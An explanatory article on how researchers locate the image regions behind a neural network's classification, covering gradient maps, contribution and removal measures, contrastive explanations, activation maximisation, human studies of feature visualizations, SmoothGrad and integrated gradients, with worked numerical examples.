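# Finding the image regions that drive a neural network's classification: deep visualization and importance functions

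## What it means for part of an image to influence a classification

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "sports car". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network correctly labels a large set of example pictures, so nobody writes its rules by hand. The finished network outputs only a number for each class. To find out why it labelled a photograph "husky", a person has only those numbers and the weights to examine.

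Since the early 2010s, researchers have built dozens of methods that mark the parts of a picture behind a network's label, usually as a coloured overlay. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) explain in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that such methods are useful in practice because a network can reach high accuracy by exploiting artefacts in its data, which cannot be detected from the accuracy figure alone. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) note in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that different methods often mark different parts of the same picture for the same network, and that the field still has no agreed idea of a "correct" explanation. Some of the disagreement arises because "influence" has at least three meanings, which can give different answers.

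### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). These numbers pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function to get its activation. This function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, t), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

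A convolutional neural network (CNN), the design that dominated image recognition in the 2010s, slides a small set of weights across the picture and computes the same sum at every position. The output is a grid called a feature map. If the weights respond to vertical edges, the map has high values wherever the picture has a vertical edge. Each layer produces many feature maps, and the next layer processes them in the same way, so later maps can respond to more complicated patterns. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps, often by keeping only the largest value in each small block. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021), CNNs usually end with a few layers in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and the last layer has one output per class.

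That output is the class score, or logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2 and 1 for two classes give probabilities of about 73% and 27%. If the second score falls to 0, the first class's probability rises to about 88%, although its own score has not changed.

Vision transformers don't use feature maps of this kind. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that cuts the picture into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-by-224 picture becomes 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the patch's position. Self-attention then updates each patch's vector with a weighted mix of the vectors of all the patches. One extra vector, the class token, belongs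 to no patch and gathers information from all of them. In a nine-patch example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten vectors go in and ten come out, and the network computes the label from the class token's vector alone.

The difference between CNNs and vision transformers matters when locating influence. Each position in an early CNN feature map depends only on a small neighbourhood of the image. In a vision transformer, self-attention is global from the start, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues stress, so even in early layers the vector at one patch's position may carry information from the opposite corner.

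Many of the methods also rely on the gradient, which lists the rate at which the class score changes when each pixel value is raised slightly and the others are held fixed. If raising a pixel value by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the rate for that pixel is 3. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all these rates in a single backward pass through the network, so the gradient takes very little computation.

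### Importance functions and deep visualization

An importance function takes a network, an image x and a class c, and gives each pixel or region i a number R_i for its influence on the class score S_c(x). These numbers, laid over the image, form an importance map. Notation varies between papers. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) mark the class with a superscript, R^c. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) write h_p = H(x, f, p) for pixel p, where the choice of scoring function f specifies the class.

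The meaning of colours also varies, which causes worse problems. In the maps of Ancona and colleagues, red marks pixels that raise the class score and blue marks pixels that lower it. Ayyar and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1, with blue at the low end. A blue patch can therefore mean "evidence against" or "unimportant", and readers need to know the method to tell which.

The definition is also very permissive, because even a rule that assigns random numbers satisfies it. Samek and colleagues show a random map for a handwritten 3, beside one that marks the whole digit and one that marks the parts that distinguish a 3 from other digits. Checking whether a map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network used, requires separate tests.

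Deep visualization, in the narrower sense, turns the activity of a network's internal units, or the patterns they respond to most strongly, into pictures. Its best-known technique, activation maximisation, generates an image that makes a chosen unit's activation or a class score as high as possible. It can produce a picture of a generic goose, for example, without using any particular photograph, whereas an importance function always starts from one.

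Early papers used the same name for both kinds of technique. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, presented one of each and called both "visualisation". Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, used "deep visualization" to cover both finding what excites a unit and finding how the network responds to one specific image. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, still list activation maximisation and importance maps together under "visualization methods", though they note that activation maximisation is poorly suited to explaining individual predictions. Montavon and colleagues use separate terms, calling a picture of what a class looks like to the network an "interpretation" and the set of features that contributed to one decision an "explanation".

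### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

Sensitivity is how a small change to a pixel would affect the class score, and the gradient measures it directly. Simonyan and colleagues rank pixels by the size of the gradient to find those that need to change least to affect the score most.

Sensitivity is informative, but it can miss the evidence actually present in the image. Montavon and colleagues explain that, for a car detector, sensitivity measures what would make the image more or less a car, while the more basic question is what makes it a car. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a partly hidden rooster. Changing the pixels that cover the bird could reconstruct the missing parts and would probably raise the "rooster" score, so sensitivity analysis marks those pixels as important even though they show whatever is in front of the rooster.

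A pixel's contribution is its share of the class score. The contributions of all pixels must sum to the image's class score minus the class score of a baseline, a reference input such as a black image that represents missing information. This property is called completeness. A pixel that lowers the score has a negative contribution.

The removal effect of region i is the class score of the full image minus the score without that region. An ordinary network cannot take a missing pixel as input, so the experimenter must fill the gap with something, perhaps grey, a blur or plausible surroundings. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 existing methods that work by simulated removal. They define each method by how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures and how it summarises the effects. They trace the reasoning to Mill's method of difference, which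 compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance. Ayyar and colleagues warn that explanation methods are correlational and make no causal inferences. That seems too strong for removal, because blanking out a region and running the network again is an experiment on the network, though not on the scene in the photograph.

A three-pixel picture shows how these meanings differ. Suppose the class score is S = 3a + b − 2c, and the pixel values are a = 0.1, b = 2 and c = 1. The score is 0.3 + 2 − 2 = 0.3. In a linear model like this, a pixel's contribution is its gradient multiplied by the difference between its value and its baseline value.

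| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Contribution, baseline (0, 0, 0) | Contribution, baseline (0.1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Sum | | | 0.3 | −1 |

The largest positive gradient belongs to a, but b makes the largest positive contribution, and a contributes little because there is so little of it in the picture. Removal gives the same ranking as contribution here, since setting b to 0 lowers the score by 2, from 0.3 to −1.7. Simonyan and colleagues introduce their method with a linear model of this form and say that the size of the weights "defines the importance" of the pixels. By that definition, a is more important than b. The definition works well for sensitivity but poorly for contribution.

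Changing the baseline changes the contributions again. The baseline (0.1, 1, 0) has a score of 1.3, so the contributions must now sum to −1. Pixel a's contribution drops to zero because the picture and the baseline have the same value there, even though the score is more sensitive to a than to any other pixel. Both baselines are valid, but one compares the picture with a blank and the other compares it with a different picture, so a map can't be fully interpreted unless its baseline is stated.

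Ancona and colleagues make the same point with money. Capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The next dollar belongs in the second investment, yet the first accounts for $105,000 of the $115,000 total. (The paper prints the second share as $1,000; ten times $1,000 is $10,000, which is also what the total requires.)

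Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that, once the baseline is fixed, three requirements determine each pixel's contribution in a linear model. The importance values must satisfy completeness, a pixel that never affects the output must get a value of zero, and the importance values of a sum of functions must be the sum of their importance values. The score S splits into 3a, b and −2c. Each term depends on a single pixel, so that pixel must receive the term's whole change from the baseline. For smooth non-linear models, they get the same formula plus a remainder, whose bound grows with the curvature of the function.

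Real networks are nonlinear, and these measures of influence no longer agree, as max pooling shows. Take S = max(a, b) for two pixels with a = 1, b = 0.9 and a baseline of zero. The gradient is 1 for a and 0 for b. Removing a lowers the score by only 0.1, because b takes its place, and removing b changes nothing. The single removal effects therefore add up to 0.1, although removing both pixels lowers the score by 1. Completeness requires the contributions to add up to 1, but it does not determine how to divide that total between the pixels. Averaging over the two orders in which the pixels could be added gives 0.55 to a and 0.45 to b. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient as the whole image is scaled up from the baseline, gives all of it to a.

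Ancona and colleagues prove a general version for the five methods they compare, one of which removes single pixels. They test whether the importance values of every possible group of pixels add up to the drop in score when the whole group is removed. This holds for all five methods if and only if the model behaves linearly, in which case the methods all give the same values. Otherwise, the sums can fail to match because one value per pixel can't record how pixels act together.

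They also saw the difference on a network that recognises handwritten digits. For a picture of a zero, integrated gradients marked the empty space in the middle as important, while removing pixels one at a time did not. They then deleted pixels in order of importance under each method. Following the ranking from single removals changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. They think this is because many pixels share a role, so removing any one of them has little effect but removing several matters.

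### Influence on which class, and rather than which other

A region's influence is always on the score of a particular class. In a photograph of a zebra beside an elephant, the stripes should matter for "zebra" and the trunk for "African elephant". A method can fail to make this distinction even when it is given the class. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) reports such a photograph, for which layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the class score back through the layers, produced the same map for both classes, showing both animals.

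The question often has to name a rival class as well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, concludes that explanations always answer "Why P rather than Q?", even when Q is unstated. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) applies that form to image classifiers. For the handwritten 3, marking the whole digit does not distinguish it from an 8. According to Samek and colleagues, the strong evidence is the horizontal bar together with the missing stroke on the left, where the pixels are blank.

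A pixel's contribution can change sign when one class's score is compared with another's. One class again has the score S = 3a + b − 2c, and a rival has the score T = 3a + 2b − 5c. On the same picture, S is 0.3 and T is −0.7, so the first class wins by 1. The margin is S − T = −b + 3c. With a zero baseline, a contributes nothing to the margin, b contributes −2 and c contributes +3. Pixel b adds the most to S but reduces the margin, while c lowers S but is the only pixel that contributes positively to the margin.

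A class's probability depends on the scores of all the classes, so measuring influence on the probability instead of the class score takes the other classes into account. Simonyan and colleagues avoided probabilities when generating class pictures because one can raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' scores. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"*, consider this dependence useful because backpropagating from the probability gives a weighted contrast with the other classes. Zintgraf and colleagues compared maps for scores and probabilities on a photograph of an elephant whose three top classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps for the three class scores looked alike, while those for the probabilities differed, with the ears making the crucial difference.

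*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) organises these questions in a taxonomy with two axes. The reference frame is whether a question concerns a class alone or a class against an alternative. Granularity ranges from a single class to a group of related classes.

| Level of detail | No rival named | Rival named |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Why husky? | Why husky and not shih-tzu? |
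| Group | Why dog? | Why car and not truck? |

Mixed questions are possible too, such as "why a sports car and not other cars?" The right map depends on the question. In their example, fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the picture shows a dog and not a cat.

Elisha and colleagues then tested ten methods on four networks, adapting some to the new questions. For each map they blacked out the most important pixels in steps, from 10% to 90% of the image, and tracked the probabilities. The methods scored higher on questions about groups than on fine distinctions between classes. With one network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the best method scored 46.0 for a group alone, 36.5 for one group against another, 25.2 for a class against one rival, and 5.3 for a class against the rest of its group. The researchers conclude that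 group questions are easier to answer faithfully. That is plausible, since classes in the same group share most of their features, but the four scores come from four different formulas, so the gaps between them are hard to interpret. Three of the four authors had also helped to create the best-scoring method. The taxonomy does not depend on these results.

Even a map that answers the right question only partly explains a classification. If it marks a husky's eyes, it doesn't show whether their colour, their shape or the dark fur around them raised the score, and Ras and colleagues caution that different people may interpret the same heatmap differently. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) therefore treats finding the influential units inside a network and working out what concepts they represent as separate steps.

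## Picturing what the network's units respond to

To work out what a unit inside a network represents, a researcher can look for images that strongly activate it. Deep visualization usually generates these images from scratch. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) divides the field into activation maximisation and code inversion. Activation maximisation generates an image that activates one unit as strongly as possible, while code inversion generates an image that reproduces the activations a particular photograph caused in a whole layer.

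### Climbing the gradient of one unit

Training adjusts a network's weights to suit a set of images. Activation maximisation, which Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Each step is

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

where x is the image, a is the activation of the chosen unit and η is the step size. The computer runs the image through the network, backpropagates from the unit to the pixels, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains, this finds a local maximum at best, and the researcher must choose the step size and when to stop.

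Simonyan and colleagues applied the technique to a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. For each class c they looked for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets how heavily large values count against the image. The network worked on images minus the average training image, so a value of zero meant "average" and not "black". They started from the all-zero image and added the average back at the end.

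The three-pixel score S = 3a + b − 2c shows the effect of the penalty. Its gradient is (3, 1, −2) everywhere, so without a penalty, gradient ascent makes the pixel values grow in magnitude without limit. With λ = 0.5, the gradient of the whole objective is (3 − a, 1 − b, −2 − c), and the ascent stops at a = 3, b = 1, c = −2. The class picture of a linear model is therefore its weights scaled by 1/(2λ).

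Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the class probability, but the pictures were less clear. This may be because the probability can rise merely when other classes' scores fall. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better pictures by maximising scores, but they suggest another possible reason: the softmax makes optimisation harder.

### Why the raw pictures look like noise

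Optimising an image without constraints to activate a unit usually produces an image that a person can't recognise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes the typical results as extreme pixel values, fine repeating patterns, and copies of a motif with no overall structure. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports the same fine patterns from unconstrained optimisation. The unit still responds strongly to these images. Adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them, exploit a similar weakness.

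Nobody has fully explained the fine patterns that appear in these visualizations. Olah and colleagues attribute them to pooling and strided convolutions (which skip positions as they slide across the image), because both leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest a further cause in the first layer. That layer's five edge filters that respond to the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five that respond to the finest. The next layer may need larger weights on the fine-pattern filters to make use of both. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by those weights, so the gradient would favour fine changes to the image.

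Their remedy is to correct the image after each gradient step:

x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

They tested four versions of the correction r.

| Correction | What it does | Fault it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Decay | Multiplies all pixel values by a number slightly below 1 | A few extreme pixels dominate the picture |
| Blur | Smooths the picture, often only every few steps to save time | Fine patterns cover the picture |
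| Clipping small pixels | Sets the pixels closest to zero to exactly zero | Faint patterns fill the space around the main object |
| Clipping small contributions | Sets pixels with little effect on the unit to zero | The same clutter, selected by effect and not by pixel value |

Measuring every pixel's effect exactly would require rerunning the network once per pixel, with that pixel set to zero. The method instead estimates the effect by multiplying the pixel's value by its gradient, summing over the three colour channels and taking the absolute value. Apart from the missing sign, this estimate is the pixel's contribution in a linear model with a zero baseline.

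Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four. Their favorite, which they used for most of their published pictures, had very light decay, a blur every fourth step and no clipping. Blurring probably had the largest effect on those pictures.

The drawback is that it also removes genuine edges. Olah and colleagues describe two other approaches. One shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, which favours patterns that still excite the unit after such changes. *SALVE* (2025) still uses random transformations, along with penalties on large and uneven pixel values, to picture features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The other approach restricts the search to images that a generative model, trained on real photographs, can produce.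 These pictures look the most realistic, but it is unclear whether a given detail came from the classifier or the generative model.

### One unit, several kinds of image

Even a clear picture can mislead if it is the only one made for a unit. A "grocery store" unit has to respond to both shelves of fruit and a shopfront, and a single run of gradient ascent may mix the two. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use the network's own activations to sort a class's training images into ten clusters. They average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and start a separate run from each average. For "grocery store", this produced rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the shop seen from the car park. The network labelled two of the produce pictures "custard apple" and "fig" with more confidence than "grocery store".

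Olah and colleagues instead generate several pictures at once and reward differences between them. A single picture of one unit suggested that it responded to the top of a dog's head. The varied pictures suggested that it responded to fur texture, as did the training images that activated it, which included a spoon of similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Because of such mixtures, Olah and colleagues suggest that single units may be the wrong thing to picture.

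### Real images and the face detector

Searching a dataset for the images that activate a unit most is simpler than generating such an image. The results are easy to recognise, and they can cover the whole range from weak to strong activation. But features often occur together in photographs, which makes it hard to tell which one the unit responds to. If every top image shows a dog's face, the unit may respond to the face or only to the eyes. In vision transformers, the whole image may not help at all, because early features often respond to a single patch. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows the patches that activate these features most instead.

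Yosinski and colleagues built a tool that combines these views. It displays every feature map of a network while the network processes live webcam video, so a user can move or cover an object and watch which maps change. For a selected channel it also shows generated pictures, the nine training images that activate the channel most, and DeconvNet projections, which trace activations back towards the pixels.

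Yosinski and colleagues found a face detector, channel 151 of the 256 in the fifth layer. ImageNet has no "face" class, although many of its photographs contain faces. The channel responded to human, cat and lion faces, and kept responding when the size, pose or lighting changed. They think the network learned to detect faces because a face is useful partial evidence for other classes. The nine training images that activated the channel most all showed human faces, so those images alone would have suggested a narrower detector. Another channel's top nine contained only dog faces, but the live view showed that it also responded to flowers on a blanket. The researchers judged all this by eye and gave no error rate for the face detector.

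### Reconstructing an image from activations

Code inversion starts from a photograph x₀ and its activations Φ(x₀) at a chosen layer. It searches for an image x that minimises the difference between Φ(x) and Φ(x₀), again with a penalty that favours natural-looking images. Details the layer has discarded can differ in the reconstruction. If a layer keeps only max(a, b), for instance, the pixel pairs (1, 0.9) and (1, 0.2) both give 1, and no method can recover b from that number alone. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reconstructed photographs this way from the second-to-last layer of a vision transformer.

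A reconstruction shows what information a layer contains, which may be far more than the network uses for a particular class. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, tries to isolate the information used for the class and turns the result into an importance map.

Shu takes one channel in the last convolutional stage and sends its activations back to the pixels, using the same derivatives as backpropagation. The raw result is noisy, so a trained correction rescales the backward signal and shifts its overall level at the boundaries between stages. The correction treats all positions alike, so it can't add shapes to the picture. Training adjusts only these scales and shifts, until a weighted sum of the channels' pictures resembles the original photograph.

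Shu makes a picture for one class by multiplying each channel's picture by the weight that connects the channel to the class, then adding up the results. The channels with positive weights and those with negative weights each give a picture of the whole scene, but most of the background cancels when the two are added. For example, if the positive channels give 5 for a patch of sky and 6 for a bird, and the negative ones give −5 and −2, the sum is 0 for the sky and 4 for the bird. On bird photographs, the bird accounted for 42.5% of the energy (the sum of squared pixel values) in each group's picture and 72.2% in the full sum.

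The importance map gives the strength of the class picture at each pixel. Shu compared it with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, class activation methods that build a coarse map from the last feature maps. The test used one CNN, ConvNeXt-Base, on photographs of birds and pets. The deletion score tracks the network's output for the class as pixels are removed, starting with the most important, so a low score is good. The insertion score tracks the same output as pixels are added in the same order, so a high score is good.

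| Measure | Birds: Shu | Birds: best of the other three | Pets: Shu | Pets: best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.762 | 0.628 | 0.817 | 0.746 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.164 | 0.409 | 0.384 | 0.571 |
| Strongest pixel lies on the animal | 0.888 | 0.705 | 0.460 | 0.409 |
| Overlap with the whole animal | 0.319 | 0.576 | 0.428 | 0.470 |

Shu's maps did best on faithfulness and on placing the strongest pixel. Score-CAM covered the whole animal better, and on birds Shu's maps had the lowest overlap of the four methods. According to Shu, the maps pick out the parts that distinguish a class, which need not fill the animal's outline. This fits the results, but the three competitors all stretch a coarse grid over the image, so some of the advantage of Shu's maps may come from their finer resolution. The comparison also includes no pixel-level method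 such as integrated gradients. The cancellation may be specific to CNNs, since on a vision transformer tested with pet photographs, the full sum did not concentrate on the animal more than both halves did.

### What a unit's picture can show about one decision

In one of Yosinski and colleagues' examples, the network's top two labels for a webcam image of a cat were "Egyptian cat" and "computer keyboard". Channel 111 responded strongly to the cat's face, and its generated pictures show catlike fur and ears. Together, the generated pictures and the feature map show what kind of pattern the channel detects and where it appears in the image.

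A picture of what a channel responds to doesn't show whether the channel mattered for the label. In a final layer that adds up weighted activations, a unit with activation 8 and weight 0.1 adds 0.8 to the class score, while a unit with activation 2 and weight 3 adds 6. The generated pictures of the two units don't show these weights. A detector can also raise several classes equally and so have no effect on which of them scores highest. Fel and colleagues distinguish "what" a unit responds to, which feature visualization addresses, from "where" the influential evidence lies, which importance maps address.

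To test whether channels matter, Shu ranked them by how strongly their pictures concentrated on the tail of one Birman cat, then switched off 70% of all channels in different orders and averaged the results over all the Birman test images. The probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when the most tail-focused channels were switched off first, 0.88 when the least tail-focused were switched off first, and 0.83 when the order was random. Ranking channels by their pictures therefore identified ones that matter for the class, although the experiment doesn't prove that those channels detect the tail.

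### Do the pictures help people predict a unit?

If a picture shows what excites a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit reacts to a change in a photograph. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with 323 people recruited online. Participants saw nine reference images for a unit, then two copies of a photograph that excited it strongly. A square covered a different part of each copy, and participants had to choose the copy that would excite the unit more, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

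People who saw pictures made with Olah and colleagues' method were right about 67% of the time, and people who saw real photographs that excite the unit did equally well. Without reference images, people were right 60% of the time. Two simple rules that use no reference images, such as always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible, reached 63%. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the public, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores. The generated pictures carry some information, but there is no sign that they isolate causes better than photographs do. The experiment covered one network and one size of square. A follow-up, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), compared many networks and found that units were no easier for people to interpret in larger models, models trained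 on more data or newer designs.

### Can the pictures mislead?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (*Don't trust your eyes*, 2023) showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualizations almost at will. They altered one classifier so that the visualizations of its final units showed arbitrary pictures, including the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same visualization, with no change in accuracy. Such manipulation is possible because generated images differ so much from photographs that a network can process the two differently. They concluded that an auditor who did not train the network can't rely on these visualizations.

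Few network owners want to deceive, so the researchers also checked an ordinary network. In each layer, they compared the activations caused by the generated picture for a class, such as "cat", with those caused by real photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The generated pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in early layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph in fine texture. The low similarity in the middle layers is more worrying, because those layers are supposed to detect object parts. The check covered final-layer units of one network and one visualization method.

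Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what such pictures can guarantee about a unit's response to new images. Suppose a unit's activation runs from 0 to 1, and a researcher knows which images produce the two extremes. Guessing 0.5 for every new image is never wrong by more than 0.5. For neural networks in general, no method based on the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error, because another network can share both extremes and respond quite differently to the images in between. This is a worst-case result, and real trained networks may be more predictable, but the pictures alone can't establish that. The researchers recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

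Newer methods address part of the criticism. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a position. Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, fixes the strengths at their average in natural photographs and adjusts only the positions, which prevents an excess of fine patterns. In a covered-square test with 174 people and three networks, people who saw MACO pictures predicted better than those who saw pictures made with Olah and colleagues' method. The latter group did not differ significantly from people shown no visualizations. The test used only class units, and no group saw real photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO pictures are more useful than photographs. *VITAL* (2025) matches the internal features of generated images to those of real ones, and reports two user studies in which people found its images easier to interpret than those from earlier methods.

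More natural pictures are not necessarily more faithful to the network. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed constraints may introduce biases from outside the network. When Fel and colleagues ran MACO on a vision transformer without its usual random crops and noise, the pictures looked less like photographs, but their class score rose from about 5 to 11.7. They also point out that if a network relies on a spurious feature, an accurate picture may have to look unnatural.

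## Importance from the gradient of the class score

Activation maximisation uses the gradient repeatedly to change an image. Computed once, at an unaltered photograph, the same gradient gives the simplest importance map.

### The gradient map

A linear model, such as the three-pixel example, has one fixed weight per pixel. A deep network does not, but very close to a particular image I₀ its score is almost linear. Simonyan and colleagues therefore use the first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with its tangent at one point:

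S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The gradient w does the job of the weights, but only for images very similar to I₀. A colour pixel has three entries in w, and the map keeps the one with the largest absolute value:

M_ij = max over k of |w_ijk|

Here i and j are the pixel's row and column, and k runs over red, green and blue. A pixel with gradients of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4 gets the value 0.9. The map no longer shows that raising the green value would lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that dropping the sign gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggest that the sign depends on context, since a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one give opposite signs. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

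Montavon and colleagues describe a version that squares each derivative. The squares add up to the squared length of the gradient, not the class score.

Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to find objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. A map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used it as a starting point for segmenting the image by colour. They modelled the object's colours from pixels in the top 5% of the map and the background's colours from pixels below the 30% quantile. The GraphCut algorithm then used both models to divide the image, and the largest connected patch of foreground was taken as the object. They drew a box around it and repeated the procedure for the network's five most likely classes.

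The localization error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on images with the objects marked. The same group's entry from the previous year, an older kind of system trained with full supervision on the same data, had an error of 50.0%. Some of the 46.4% comes from wrong labels rather than wrong boxes, since the network's five guesses missed the correct class for 17.7% of validation images. The gradient clearly carries information about where an object is, but colour segmentation drew the final outlines, and there is no separate score for the maps.

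### Noise and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps usually look speckled, with strong values on pixels that seem unrelated to the object. Smilkov and colleagues consider whether these pixels really affect the classification, or whether the derivatives fluctuate so quickly that their values at any one image mean little. To look for such fluctuations, they computed the derivatives along a path from a photograph to a copy with an invisible amount of added noise. The network classified every image along the path correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed greatly.

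Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many noisy copies:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε_k), where each ε_k is random noise with standard deviation σ

Noise of 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values worked best, and averaging over more than 50 noisy copies made little further visible difference. The same averaging works with other gradient-based methods.

Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and judged the SmoothGrad maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, gave the sharpest maps on some images but failed on others. These judgements were made by eye, and a tidier map is not necessarily more faithful. SmoothGrad also measures something slightly different from the plain gradient, because it averages sensitivity over noisy images that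 may be unlike the network's training data. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle, up to 12.6%, to noisy copies whose pixel values fall outside the valid range.

### Saturation, and multiplying by the input

Smoothing does little for a feature that already has its full effect. Take a network with one input and the output

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.2 also gives almost exactly 0, because a noisy copy of x would have to fall five standard deviations below 2 to reach the slope.

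Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to show that the gradient violates an axiom they call sensitivity. The axiom requires that if an image and its baseline differ in only one feature and the network gives them different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero value. Saturation is common in real networks. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, gradually brightened photographs from black and plotted the class score. The score rose early and then levelled off, so the gradient at the full-brightness photograph is measured on the flat part of the curve.

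A simple way to move from sensitivity towards contribution is to multiply the gradient by the pixel value:

R_i = x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i

Multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient gives importance only to pixels that are present in the image and affect the class score. The same rule gave the contributions in the three-pixel example with a zero baseline. Montavon and colleagues show that these values also add up to the class score in deep ReLU networks without added constants (biases), because doubling the image then doubles the score. Most networks have biases, so the values may not add up to the score.

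Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't fix saturation, since an input of 2 times a gradient of 0 is still 0. It can also count the same evidence twice. For f = xy at (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 1), so each input gets 1 and the total is 2, although the output is 1. Smilkov and colleagues also warn that part of the sharpness of these maps may come from the photograph itself, because an edge in the picture produces an edge in the product even where the gradient has none.

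### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' method, integrated gradients, follows the output all the way from a baseline x′ to the image x. It blends the two in gradually changing proportions, averages the gradient over all the blends, and multiplies by the difference between image and baseline:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the network's output for the class, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the image). In the saturated example, the input moves from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 1/2, and the result is 2 × 1/2 = 1. For f = xy, both inputs equal α on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The gradient with respect to x is y, and the gradient with respect to y is x, so both average 1/2. Each input gets 1/2, and these add up to the output, 1.

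| Function and input | Output | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| xy at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 + 1 | 1/2 + 1/2 |

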